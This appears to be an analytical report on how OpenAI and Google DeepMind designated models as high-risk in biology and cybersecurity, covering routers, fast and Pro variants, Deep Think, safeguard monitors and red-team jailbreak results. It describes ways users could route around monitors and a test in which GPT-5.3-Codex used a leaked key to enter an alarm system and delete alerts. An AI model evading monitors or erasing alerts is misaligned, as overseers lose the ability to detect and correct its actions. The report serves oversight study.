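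OpenAI's own tests gave similar results. On multiple-choice questions about hands-on knowledge, o3 still scored highest. ChatGPT agent still scored highest on a test about errors in published protocols. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-5-thinking came first, one percentage point ahead of o3. OpenAI had built this new test from 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that were not available online.

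Two models with nearly the same measured ability in biology had opposite designations. OpenAI explained that gpt-5-thinking was "on the cusp" of High and that it wanted to be ready for future updates to the model, which might be more capable. This is sensible preparation, but it also means that readers can learn little from the designation about how gpt-5-thinking differed from models without one.

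OpenAI's discussion of the biology tests includes no results for gpt-5-main, the two mini models or the nano model. The closest evidence is from HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations.

| Model | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 46.2% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 40.3% |
| o3 | 31.6% |
| gpt-5-main | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% |

The quality of a model's medical advice is a poor proxy for its ability to help with a weapon, but these scores suggest that the fast model was weaker than the reasoning model and probably weaker than o3. They also help explain why OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking-mini the biology safeguards without designating it as High, since it scored nearly as well as the full model.

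A model's size and speed aren't a reliable guide to what it can do. In OpenAI's simulated computer networks, gpt-5-thinking-mini did better than gpt-5-thinking, which a developer testing only its flagship would have missed. The smaller model solved one scenario without help in two of 30 attempts, while the larger model solved none. With hints, the smaller model also became the first to solve a harder scenario involving an online shop.

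### One conversation through the router

Suppose a student on ChatGPT's free plan in August 2025 asks what temperature yeast grows best at for a school project. The router classifies the question as easy and sends it to gpt-5-main, which answers at once. OpenAI doesn't list a High designation for this model. The model has had safe-completion training, but OpenAI doesn't state whether a biology monitor checks the reply or whether anyone scans the conversation for signs of weapons work.

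Next she pastes in her notes on three failed batches and asks ChatGPT to think hard about what went wrong. The router chooses a model based on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the tools it needs and explicit requests like hers, so it picks gpt-5-thinking. The High designation now applies, along with the same biology monitors as for ChatGPT agent and similar account checks. OpenAI didn't test the monitors again for GPT-5, and it doesn't say whether they also review what gpt-5-main wrote earlier in the conversation.

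The free plan allowed ten GPT-5 messages every five hours, according to BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts*. Neowin's *GPT-5 upgrade sparks backlash from ChatGPT Plus users over new usage limits* reports that messages the router moved to the reasoning model did not count toward the limits. Once a user reached the limit, ChatGPT fell back on a mini model, and the user couldn't easily tell which one. With gpt-5-thinking-mini, the monitors and account checks continued, although OpenAI never designated that model High. OpenAI gave gpt-5-main-mini no biology designation and described no biology monitor for it.

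Routing doesn't matter for a harmless question about yeast, but if the person asking intends harm, the safeguards could depend on how difficult the question looked and how many messages came before it. The factors OpenAI lists for the router don't include the danger of the subject. OpenAI could have added it, and a few months later it mentioned sending people to safer models as a possible response to conversations about mental health. It also kept training the router on which answers people preferred and when they switched models, so the share of biology questions that reached the designated model could change without anyone at OpenAI reconsidering a designation.

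TechRadar's *GPT-5 just got a big new upgrade* reports that within a week of the launch, OpenAI let users choose Auto, Fast, Thinking or Thinking-mini directly. If the monitors did cover only the thinking models, anyone could avoid them by selecting Fast, though they would get a weaker model. That may be acceptable, but only if gpt-5-main was too weak to help a novice make a weapon, and OpenAI's account of its biology tests doesn't show that it was.

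### Developers choose the model themselves

The API had no router, so developers chose gpt-5-thinking, its mini version or nano by name. OpenAI had never before offered an API model that it treated as High. When a dangerous request arrives through the API, OpenAI may not know whether it came from the developer or from one of the developer's customers, a problem ChatGPT doesn't have.

OpenAI introduced a field called "safety_identifier", which lets a developer mark which customer sent each request. If OpenAI saw repeated requests for harmful biology content, it would recommend that the developer use the field, and it could cut off a developer who declined. It could also demand identity or payment details, hold back an answer until the monitor had checked it, and stop an answer partway through. These rules covered gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini.

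Nineteen outside testers with PhDs in biology spent about 380 hours over ten days trying to get dangerous answers from gpt-5-thinking through the API. They reported 46 possible jailbreaks. Three produced information that OpenAI considered practically useful for a weapon, and OpenAI found that its monitor would have blocked those three. The UK AI Security Institute, which had inside information about the monitors, found one jailbreak that got past every layer of protection. OpenAI was still patching it when it published the model's system card, and argued that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many alerts and eventually lost their account.

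None of this work covers gpt-5-thinking-nano. OpenAI reports the model's scores on ordinary safety tests but leaves it out of the discussion of biology. This is probably the least worrying omission, because nano answered only 11 percent of questions correctly on a test of factual knowledge, compared with 55 percent for gpt-5-thinking. Still, OpenAI could have ruled nano out as a biological risk in one sentence.

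### The fast line without a designation

After GPT-5, OpenAI called its fast models "Instant". It published safety documents for three more of them before it designated one.

| Release | What OpenAI wrote about biology |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, November 12, 2025 | Treats "GPT-5.1" as High, without separating Instant from Thinking |
| GPT-5.2, December 11, 2025 | Names GPT-5.2 Thinking as High, but also writes of "this launch" and "these models" |
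| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | Doesn't discuss the Preparedness Framework |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 5, 2026 | First Instant model treated as High |

The wording for GPT-5.1 is the most confusing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) covers both models and states that OpenAI continues to treat "GPT-5.1" as High, which, taken literally, includes Instant. A month later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) listed only the thinking versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 as High. The later account is presumably right, but readers of the November addendum could not have known this.

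GPT-5.1 Instant could also now decide to think before answering. The fast model had been treated as less capable partly because it didn't reason, and this change began to weaken that justification. The software developer Simon Willison noted that Instant decides when to think, Thinking decides how hard to think, and Auto decides which of the two gets the question. He found this more confusing than the original routing. OpenAI published no new biology results for either model in the addendum.

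For GPT-5.2, OpenAI ran the biology tests again but discussed individual results only for GPT-5.2 Thinking, the reasoning model. On December 11, 2025, the day it released GPT-5.2, OpenAI stopped automatically sending hard questions from users on the free and low-cost Go plans to the reasoning model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that GPT-5.2 Instant became their default. The change affected hundreds of millions of people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

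If the student had asked about her failed yeast batches that winter, Instant would have answered. Many conversations had moved from a model with a High designation to one without. The change wasn't necessarily more dangerous, since the same people also lost automatic access to the more capable model, but it shows how a business decision can change how much of a product a designation covers. The Decoder noted in February 2026 that developers could also get GPT-5.2 Instant through the API. OpenAI didn't state whether the API rules for High models applied to it.

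In March, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026) announced an update to "ChatGPT's most-used model". The short *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) that accompanied it refers back to the approach for GPT-5.2 Instant and reports a perfect score for avoiding disallowed answers about biology. GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.2 Instant also had perfect scores. The test measures whether a model gives answers it shouldn't, not what it is able to do, and three perfect scores in a row suggest that the questions were too easy to reveal much.

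### GPT-5.5 Instant reaches High

On May 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant to all ChatGPT users and through the API. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) treats the model as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI explains that it treated GPT-5.5 Instant as having High cybersecurity capability because it performed about as well as GPT-5.4 Thinking, released two months earlier. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes that earlier model as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability. GPT-5.5 Instant scored higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking on professional hacking puzzles and on CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can find and exploit real flaws in web applications.

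The third test used 13 simulated networks. OpenAI gave each model 16 attempts at each network and counted one success as a pass. GPT-5.5 Instant passed ten, GPT-5.4 Thinking nine and GPT-5.5 Thinking twelve. The one-network difference between GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking is small, and the results are somewhat noisy. GPT-5.5 Instant failed a basic exercise in keeping contact with a captured machine but passed an expanded version of it.

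OpenAI ran these tests with reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long the model works before answering, at "xhigh". It released Instant with the effort set to low. The designation therefore reflects what the model could do at xhigh, and the product people used was probably less capable. Even at xhigh, GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than GPT-5.5 Thinking, which is good evidence that it was a separate model, not just GPT-5.5 Thinking with less time to reason.

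OpenAI can raise the reasoning effort at any time without further training, so a rating based on the low setting could have suddenly become outdated.

The biology decision came with no such explanation. The published results are mixed:

- On virology questions, GPT-5.5 Instant beat the median expert's 22.1 percent, as did every model in the comparison.
- On errors in published protocols, it stayed below the 54 percent that a group of scientists reached together.
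- On hands-on knowledge, it just passed the experts' 80 percent if refusals count as correct answers, and fell short if they don't. OpenAI's other recent models did the same.
- On TroubleshootingBench, it scored below the comparison models and below the 36.4 percent that marks a strong expert.

The designation brought safeguards that the model needed. OpenAI tested how often GPT-5.5 Instant responded safely to a hard set of artificial biology prompts, first on its own and then with the automated monitors on.

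| Model | Safe responses, model alone | With monitors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 89.4% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 81.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 48.1% | 92.3% |

On its own, GPT-5.5 Instant responded unsafely to about half of these prompts. The monitors stopped roughly 85 percent of those failures. The prompts were deliberately difficult, and on data resembling real use the model alone was safe 98.9 percent of the time. Still, the monitors provided most of the protection against a determined user. OpenAI hasn't published results from the same test for earlier Instant models, so nobody outside the company knows whether they failed as often.

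Paying customers could keep using the older GPT-5.3 Instant for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Plus and Go subscribers were switched to a mini version after 160 messages in three hours, according to an OpenAI help page for GPT-5.5. OpenAI doesn't mention that mini model in the GPT-5.5 Instant card, so the last step of the student's conversation was as unclear in May 2026 as in August 2025.

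### Whether the fast models were really less capable

In cybersecurity, the reasoning and fast models did differ for part of these nine months. In December 2025, OpenAI judged that none of the GPT-5.2 models had a plausible chance of reaching the High threshold. GPT-5.4 Thinking received the safeguards in March 2026, and the fast models received them about two months later, in May.

Biology is harder to judge, because gpt-5-thinking had the designation from the start and OpenAI discussed no biology capability results for any fast model until GPT-5.5 Instant. The HealthBench scores make it likely that gpt-5-main was well behind gpt-5-thinking in biology in August 2025. The fast models later gained the ability to reason when a task required it, and by May 2026 one of them could match a recent reasoning model at hacking. The gap in biology probably shrank over the same period, but no published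 evidence shows when, or whether, a fast model came close enough to the threshold to need the safeguards.

The May results don't settle the question either. GPT-5.5 Instant did poorly on TroubleshootingBench, the test designed to be hardest to pass by looking things up. If OpenAI treated the model as High anyway, it may have applied a stricter standard than it had to GPT-5.3 Instant two months before, or it may have found it simpler to protect the whole family once the cybersecurity results required new safeguards on Instant. OpenAI hasn't given its reasons, but either explanation would mean that part of the gap came from a change in policy.

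The lack of a designation is also weak evidence of safety. OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High because it could not rule out the danger and expected stronger updates. It also updated the fast models often, but it never published a statement that they had no plausible chance of reaching High in biology, as it did for a whole family of models in cybersecurity. Such a statement may well have been justified in August 2025, when gpt-5-main scored below o3 on difficult medical questions. By March 2026, after three more releases, justifying it would have required new biology results, and the GPT-5.3 Instant card has none.

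## Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and OpenAI's Pro settings

OpenAI's fast models were weaker than its main reasoning model, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and the Pro option in OpenAI's ChatGPT were meant to be stronger than the companies' ordinary reasoning models. They were sold to people with hard problems who were willing to wait for an answer. Both use parallel test-time compute, in which the system runs several lines of reasoning on a question at once and combines them into one answer.

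In August 2025, Google tested Deep Think for a full set of dangerous capabilities and could not rule out that it had reached a critical level. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-pro the same month and did not repeat its safety tests for it. The companies' testing differed partly because Google had trained Deep Think further, while OpenAI's Pro option was only a way of running gpt-5-thinking.

### Several attempts at once

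A reasoning model usually follows one line of thought. It can backtrack from a mistake, but it may still spend most of its effort on a poor initial idea. Parallel reasoning lets the system start from several ideas and keep the one that works best.

Suppose a model finds the right approach to a problem in 20 percent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.2)ⁿ, or about 89 percent for ten attempts. But the user receives one answer, so the system still has to pick out a good attempt. This is fairly easy for a computer program, which can be tested, but much harder for advice about a laboratory procedure, where a wrong step can look as plausible as the right one. The attempts also aren't really independent, because a fact the model never learned will be missing from all ten.

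A determined user can imitate the setting by sending the same question to the ordinary version ten times and comparing the replies, which is a good reason to count parallel reasoning among the ordinary model's capabilities. But a novice often can't tell which of the ten replies is correct, so a system that picks well gives the novice a capability that the ordinary version doesn't.

### Deep Think was more than a setting

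Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes Deep Think as "an enhanced reasoning model" in the Gemini 2.5 family. The company gave Deep Think additional reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, using data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. It also gave the model a selected set of good solutions to mathematics problems. The extra training made Deep Think a different model from Gemini 2.5 Pro, just as ChatGPT agent's model differed from o3.

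| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions in many subjects | 21.6% | 34.8% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 31.6% | 60.7% |
| AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems | 74.2% | 87.6% |

The Olympiad result is the best evidence of where the gain came from. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score is the best of 32 attempts, while Deep Think's is from a single attempt. If Deep Think added only repetition, giving the older model 32 attempts should have closed much of the gap. A good part of the gain therefore probably came from the extra training or a better way of combining the lines of reasoning.

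According to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*, the public Deep Think was a variant of the system that had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. Google gave that stronger system, which took hours to work through problems, only to a select group of mathematicians and researchers. The model card reports bronze-level performance, so its scores describe the faster public version.

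### An alert threshold and a critical level

Google DeepMind uses two thresholds for each danger. The critical capability level is the point at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless safeguards are in place. The alert threshold is lower, to give the company time. Google tests its strongest models at intervals, so it sets the alert threshold low enough that if a model stays below it, the company can assume that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level.

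When a model passes the alert threshold, Google can no longer be sure that it can wait for the next scheduled test, so it has to examine the model more closely. Passing the threshold does not necessarily mean that the model has become dangerous.

Besides running scheduled tests, Google DeepMind evaluates any model that might be an exceptional jump over earlier ones. It ran the full set of tests on Deep Think because of "exceptional differences" from the Gemini 2.5 Pro models it had already evaluated. A large rise in general ability was enough to prompt the testing, before anyone had shown a rise in dangerous ability.

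The level at issue was CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) Uplift Level 1. A model reaches this level if it can significantly help someone with few resources use scientific methods that also have peaceful uses, making that person substantially more able to cause a mass-casualty event. Google measures this help against what the same person could do without generative AI, a baseline similar to OpenAI's.

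Google found that Deep Think had enough technical knowledge, in some scenarios and at some stages, to reach the alert threshold. In its results table, Google entered "more evaluation needed" for whether the model had reached the critical level, while the other dangers have a yes or no. Google released Deep Think with added safeguards because it could not rule out the critical level.

Google's designation is precautionary, much like OpenAI's for ChatGPT agent two weeks earlier, but it is easier to interpret because Google used two thresholds. It reported one as reached and the other as undecided, so readers can distinguish the finding from the precaution.

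### The evidence about weapons

Google relied most on expert red-teaming, in which specialists act as attackers and try to get useful help from the model. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through scenarios covering everything a person with few resources would need to carry out an attack. Google chose the scenarios partly because of early signs from its regular tests.

Google then asked the experts how much the model would raise a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. The experts disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed in the first place, but they estimated that Deep Think was substantially more helpful than searching the web for some parts of the process. Google DeepMind doesn't publish the estimates, and it withholds the details of the scenarios to prevent misuse. This is reasonable, but outsiders can't check the most important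 evidence.

Web search also differs slightly from the baseline in the definition. It was a sensible stand-in for a world without generative AI, but comparing Deep Think with it doesn't show how much Deep Think added to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which people could already use. A comparison with 2.5 Pro would be the most useful one for judging a decision to single out one version.

The question sets come closer to providing it. Google gave its models multiple-choice questions from three outside collections:

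- an early version of SecureBio's virology test
- three parts of LAB-Bench, on laboratory protocols, DNA cloning and genetic sequences
- the biology and chemistry questions from a set that serves as a proxy for knowledge about weapons of mass destruction

Google shuffled the answer choices over 100 runs to reduce the effects of chance and answer order. Deep Think scored higher than the best earlier Gemini model on every question set. Google treats the knowledge tested as necessary but not sufficient for serious help with a weapon.

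Experts also graded longer answers to open-ended questions on biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Some were questions a non-expert might ask, and others required a PhD and years of experience. Deep Think's answers were often more detailed, and sometimes more accurate, than earlier models' answers to the same prompts. In some areas, its answers were precise and realistic enough that someone might be able to act on them. But it did not consistently or completely get the user through all the hardest steps. Google had no internal test of this kind for chemistry and left that subject to outside groups.

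Those groups had only interim results when Google released the model. They found that Deep Think was good at breaking down complex questions, had become better at planning, and sometimes gave specific, usable technical help. But its answers were inconsistent, and it made mistakes that only someone with expertise would notice. This limitation matters because the critical level concerns people without much expertise, who might follow a bad answer for weeks.

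The evidence supports the alert better than it supports the critical level. The experts saw the model give substantial help with parts of an attack, but nobody reported that it could guide a poorly equipped person through an entire attack. Google's choice to keep studying the question while adding safeguards fits that evidence.

### Little change in hacking

Deep Think did only slightly better in cybersecurity than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had already reached the alert threshold for helping with major cyberattacks. This suggests that parallel reasoning does not make a model more dangerous in every area. Deep Think remained above the alert threshold and below the critical level. Google had safeguards in place and was testing more often, but it had no reason to single out Deep Think in this area.

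Deep Think solved 73 of 76 easy hacking challenges, all 13 medium ones and 3 of 13 hard ones. On a second set, built around the skills needed in real attacks, it solved 4 of 12 hard challenges. Google considered the results an improvement, but not a substantial one on the first set. Outside testers' interim results were consistent with Google's assessment.

Google's scoring may partly explain this. Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of many attempts. On the hard challenges in the second set, it gave both Deep Think and the Gemini 2.5 Pro models 50 attempts. That many attempts gives the ordinary model much of the benefit of parallel reasoning, because the test shows whether each break-in worked.

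Deep Think also performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of AI research tasks, scoring higher on some and lower on others. The "exceptional differences" therefore varied by field, from large in mathematics to noticeable in biology and chemistry to small in the kinds of computer work that Google tested.

### Safeguards for one version

To design Deep Think's weapons-related safeguards, Google first identified the difficult steps an attacker could not skip. It then added measures in the model and the surrounding system to stop Deep Think from giving material help with an attack.

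Google combined these measures with rate limits, which cap how much a person can use the model. Google reasoned that building such a weapon takes a long time and would require many exchanges. Each blocked answer uses up part of the attacker's allowance, and each further attempt gives Google another chance to notice. A rate limit is part of the product rather than the model, since the same weights could answer any number of questions if Google allowed it. It also protects only the version that has it, so a person who ran out of Deep Think messages could take the easier questions to another model.

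Google also monitored use after the fact. An automated system flagged suspicious conversations, and people, including specialists in these weapons, reviewed them. The company could disable accounts in egregious cases. Because this review didn't have to finish before the user saw an answer, Google could use slower and more powerful methods. But Google might discover a dangerous answer only after someone had read it, so it had to rely more on the measures that worked during the conversation.

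Google DeepMind brought all of this together in an internal safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards had dealt with the risks it had found. Its Responsibility and Safety Council, a governance body, reviewed the argument before launch. Google described the kinds of protection it used but, unlike OpenAI with ChatGPT agent, published no figures on how well its monitors worked, so outsiders could not estimate how often the protections failed.

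The designation did not change how Google protected the weights. Google's framework calls for the second of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND when a model reaches CBRN Uplift Level 1, and the company's security already matched that level. Google therefore did not have to decide whether closely related weights also needed stronger protection, a question that arises whenever a developer singles out one version. The designation was also an easier decision than it would have been if it had required months of new security work.

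Deep Think also shows how difficult it is to define exactly what a designation covers. Google tested a preliminary implementation that differed slightly from the released version, which had a different thinking prompt and a configuration that handled long answers better. Google didn't believe the differences affected its assessment, and they do sound minor. But Deep Think's ability depends partly on how it runs, including its instructions and the length of its answers. A developer could keep adjusting these for months without changing the model's weights, and at some point the system would no longer be the one originally tested.

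### Google clears Deep Think and changes the standard

Three months later, Google DeepMind reported in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that further analysis had confirmed that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did not reach the critical level, a question it had left open in August. A precautionary policy should produce both correct suspicions, like OpenAI's about Astra in 2026, and incorrect ones, like Google's about Deep Think.

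Google had also rewritten its framework in September. The old definition covered models that substantially increased a low-resourced person's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. The new one covers models whose help to people with low to medium resources would lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google considers the new definition closer to real-world danger because it is no longer based mainly on the model's ability in isolation.

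The change makes it hard to compare Deep Think with its successor. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench's cloning questions and about the same on SecureBio's virology test, yet Google placed it below the alert threshold that Deep Think had reached. These scores don't suggest that the newer model was less capable in biology, so the difference must come partly from the standard or from other evidence.

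Red-teamers found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved time by summarizing public information. Outside testers thought it might save time for technically trained people but gave others little help and sometimes hindered them. Google DeepMind still kept its weapons safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution. By then, the safeguards no longer depended on whether a model had passed the alert threshold.

### Deep Think becomes a mode

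Google also redefined Deep Think with Gemini 3. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes it as "an optional setting" of Gemini 3 Pro. The November framework report has one set of main results, for Gemini 3 Pro, and no separate entry for Deep Think.

This arrangement caused problems in February 2026, when Google announced a major upgrade to Deep Think in *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. Google made the new version available to AI Ultra subscribers and gave selected researchers and companies early access through the API. It published impressive scores but no safety results. The blogger thezvi reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin asked whether he had missed the system card. Google eventually said that the increase in ability did not trigger its framework's requirements, but that it had run additional tests and would share them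 soon.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics were missing a larger problem. A model's ability now depends on how much computing power it uses on each question, and anyone could build a system around an existing model that used more than Deep Think did. Brown wanted developers to measure what a model can do with, for example, $1,000 of computing and good supporting software. If they had done that for Gemini 3 Pro, releasing Deep Think would not have changed the safety assessment much.

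thezvi accepted part of this but thought it left Google with work to do either way. If outsiders could already match Google's method, Google should have tested the original model with a similar method. If they couldn't, the new version needed its own tests. Working out how to spend $1,000 usefully on one question is also difficult, and a company that does it for its customers removes that difficulty for malicious ones too.

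Both assumed that the weights had stayed the same, but they had changed. The upgraded Deep Think ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model that Google released under its own name shortly afterward. Until then, subscribers were using the new model under the name of a mode of the old one. Google may well have tested it properly before release, but outsiders could not tell that there was a new model to ask about.

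Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports the assessment of Deep Think as part of the model's own evaluation, most of which Google ran in Deep Think mode. This is a sensible way to handle a setting, because if the strongest way of running a model stays below a threshold, the weaker ways very probably do too.

In Deep Think mode, the model gave highly accurate and usable information about weapons, but its instructions for critical stages were still not novel or complete enough to reach the critical level. It remained below the alert threshold. It averaged 1.27 on the AI research tasks, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro, on a scale relative to human-written solutions. Both the model and the mode had changed, so the gain can't be attributed to either one alone.

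Cybersecurity is the exception, because Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro there both with and without Deep Think. For the same spending on computing, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think on. Even with a great deal of computing, the mode showed no sign of greater hacking ability, although it costs more and does better at mathematics.

Google has since added tracked capability levels to its thresholds in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. According to frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels call for proportionate assessment and safeguards when a risk is significant but still below the critical level. The update also raised the security standard for misuse risks above the RAND level that Deep Think had met. The headings for the misuse assessments in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety &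 Security Report* (2026) are organized by type of danger, and none names Deep Think. This is consistent with an evaluation of the model as a whole, but headings alone can't establish which modes Google tested.

### OpenAI's Pro settings

OpenAI initially took the opposite approach. In August 2025, it described gpt-5-thinking-pro as gpt-5-thinking with parallel test-time compute. It considered gpt-5-thinking's safety results strong proxies for Pro's and saw no need to repeat the tests.

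This assumption mattered less for biology, because OpenAI was already treating gpt-5-thinking as High and Pro had the same designation. Stronger results could only have suggested possible Critical capability or shown that the safeguards needed to be tighter. The assumption mattered more for cybersecurity, where OpenAI had placed the whole GPT-5 series below High. A setting that improves a model's answers could, in principle, raise its capability above a threshold that the ordinary version doesn't reach.

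By April 2026, OpenAI had become more careful. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) again describes Pro as the same underlying model with parallel compute and generally uses GPT-5.5's results as proxies for Pro's. But OpenAI tested Pro separately in certain cases where it judged that the setting could materially affect the risk or the safeguards required.

One of those tests covered basic biochemistry skills, such as predicting the products of chemical reactions and the effects of mutations on proteins. OpenAI considers these skills correlated with biological risk, though they don't contribute directly to a weapon.

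| Model or setting | Biochemistry score | Gain over GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 30.97% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 32.32% | 1.35 points |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.26% | 8.29 points |

GPT-5.5 scored 1.35 points higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking. Turning on Pro added another 6.94 points, about five times as much, without changing the weights. The ordinary model's score was therefore a poor estimate of Pro's, at least on this test.

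OpenAI had decided in advance that a 30 percent jump between models would call for further investigation. It compares GPT-5.5's gain of 1.35 points with that figure, which suggests that it means percentage points. Measured that way, Pro's gain was far below the threshold. As a proportion of the earlier score, however, the gain was about 27 percent, which is close to it. A threshold of 30 points would also be very lenient on a test where the previous model scored 31, because a new model would have to almost double that score to prompt an investigation.

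Pro also scored 81.67 percent on the multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, above the expert consensus of 80 percent. GPT-5.5 fell below 80 percent when OpenAI did not count refusals as correct answers. The margin is small, but a developer that cites expert scores as a reference point should know which of its settings exceed them.

The cybersecurity results were less striking. On CVE-Bench, which tests the ability to find and exploit flaws in web applications, GPT-5.5 and Pro both did slightly better than earlier models. OpenAI did not run Pro on its professional hacking puzzles, because GPT-5.5 had already scored too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish stronger models.

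To judge whether GPT-5.5 had reached Critical capability in cybersecurity, OpenAI used a more demanding test than switching on Pro. It gave the model software that could run many parallel lines of investigation for days, and had it look for flaws in browsers and other well-defended programs. GPT-5.5 found credible flaws but did not turn any of them into a complete working attack. This test is close to what Brown had proposed in February, since it measures what the weights can do with a lot of computing, whichever product a customer buys.

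## OpenAI's cybersecurity designations in 2026, from Codex to GPT-5.6

Until February 2026, OpenAI treated models as High only in biology and chemistry. It then gave its first High designation in cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Over the next five months, OpenAI extended the designation to a general-purpose reasoning model, then to the fast chat model GPT-5.5 Instant, and finally to every member of the GPT-5.6 family, including the cheapest.

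A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes an existing bottleneck to attacking at scale. It could do this by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that scores on hacking puzzles rose from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In that model's system card, OpenAI predicted that its models would soon cross the High threshold, and it began planning as though each new model might reach it.

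### Three tests for a coding model

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, for use in its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a model that combines the coding ability of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2. The model had its own weights, so OpenAI was not rating one model differently in two products. OpenAI never released a GPT-5.3 Thinking, so the model also had no general-purpose counterpart.

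To decide what to test, OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm. It concluded that all of them had required the same three skills and matched each skill to a test.

| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting advanced flaws | Professional hacking puzzles | About the same | About the same |
| Working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection | CVE-Bench, on real flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
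| Carrying out a whole attack toward a goal | 15 simulated networks | 8 passed | 12 passed |

OpenAI set a "canary threshold" for each test, a score meant to give early warning. It considered strong results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. The puzzles follow scripted paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated networks have no defenders to notice an intruder. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds. OpenAI could no longer rule out High capability, so it designated the model High as a precaution.

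The simulated networks provided the clearest evidence of progress. In one, the model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out its flaw and take over the server. Earlier models had succeeded only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses. In another, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alarms, found a key that OpenAI had left in a log by mistake, and used it to enter the alarm system and delete the alerts. Once OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model failed that scenario.

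The evidence for a jump in consistency is weaker. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex had not reached High because it was not consistent enough, and OpenAI uses CVE-Bench to test consistency. It ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap between 87 and 90 percent is about three attempts out of 102. Either the threshold happened to fall in that narrow gap, or OpenAI judged consistency on more than this test.

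Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found little change overall. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86 percent of attempts at Irregular's network-attack challenges, compared with 68 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex and 100 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking. It did slightly worse than the other two at researching and exploiting flaws, and solved none of the company's long, multi-stage scenarios. Irregular ran the models with different supporting software, which makes small differences hard to interpret. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the High designation as a precaution that early-warning scores can trigger.

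Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less careful about the distinction. Fortune (2026) quotes him calling GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, although OpenAI said in its announcement that day that it had no definitive evidence the model could fully automate attacks.

### Safeguards that used weaker models

Cybersecurity is harder to police than biological weapons because defenders and attackers need many of the same skills. Someone a company hires to break into its own network needs nearly the same help as a criminal. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex to help with most dual-use work and to refuse clearly harmful actions, such as stealing credentials from someone else's system.

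As with ChatGPT agent, a fast classifier picked out relevant content and a slower reasoning model judged it. OpenAI also sent some suspicious users' requests to a less capable model that it had rated below High. This rerouting works as a safeguard for the designated model only if OpenAI was right to rate the other model lower.

Users could avoid some of these restrictions by verifying their identity through a program called Trusted Access for Cyber. At first, anyone logged in could use the model's advanced abilities, but people who often did high-risk security work had to verify. OpenAI launched the program together with the model, whereas the equivalent program for biologists had not been ready when ChatGPT agent came out.

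On a deliberately hard test set, the monitor caught 88.8 percent of the model's dangerous responses, but only 24.1 percent of its alarms about responses were correct. It caught 77.8 percent of users' dangerous prompts, and 37.1 percent of its alarms about prompts were correct. OpenAI acknowledged that so many false alarms could delay its staff in finding real attackers.

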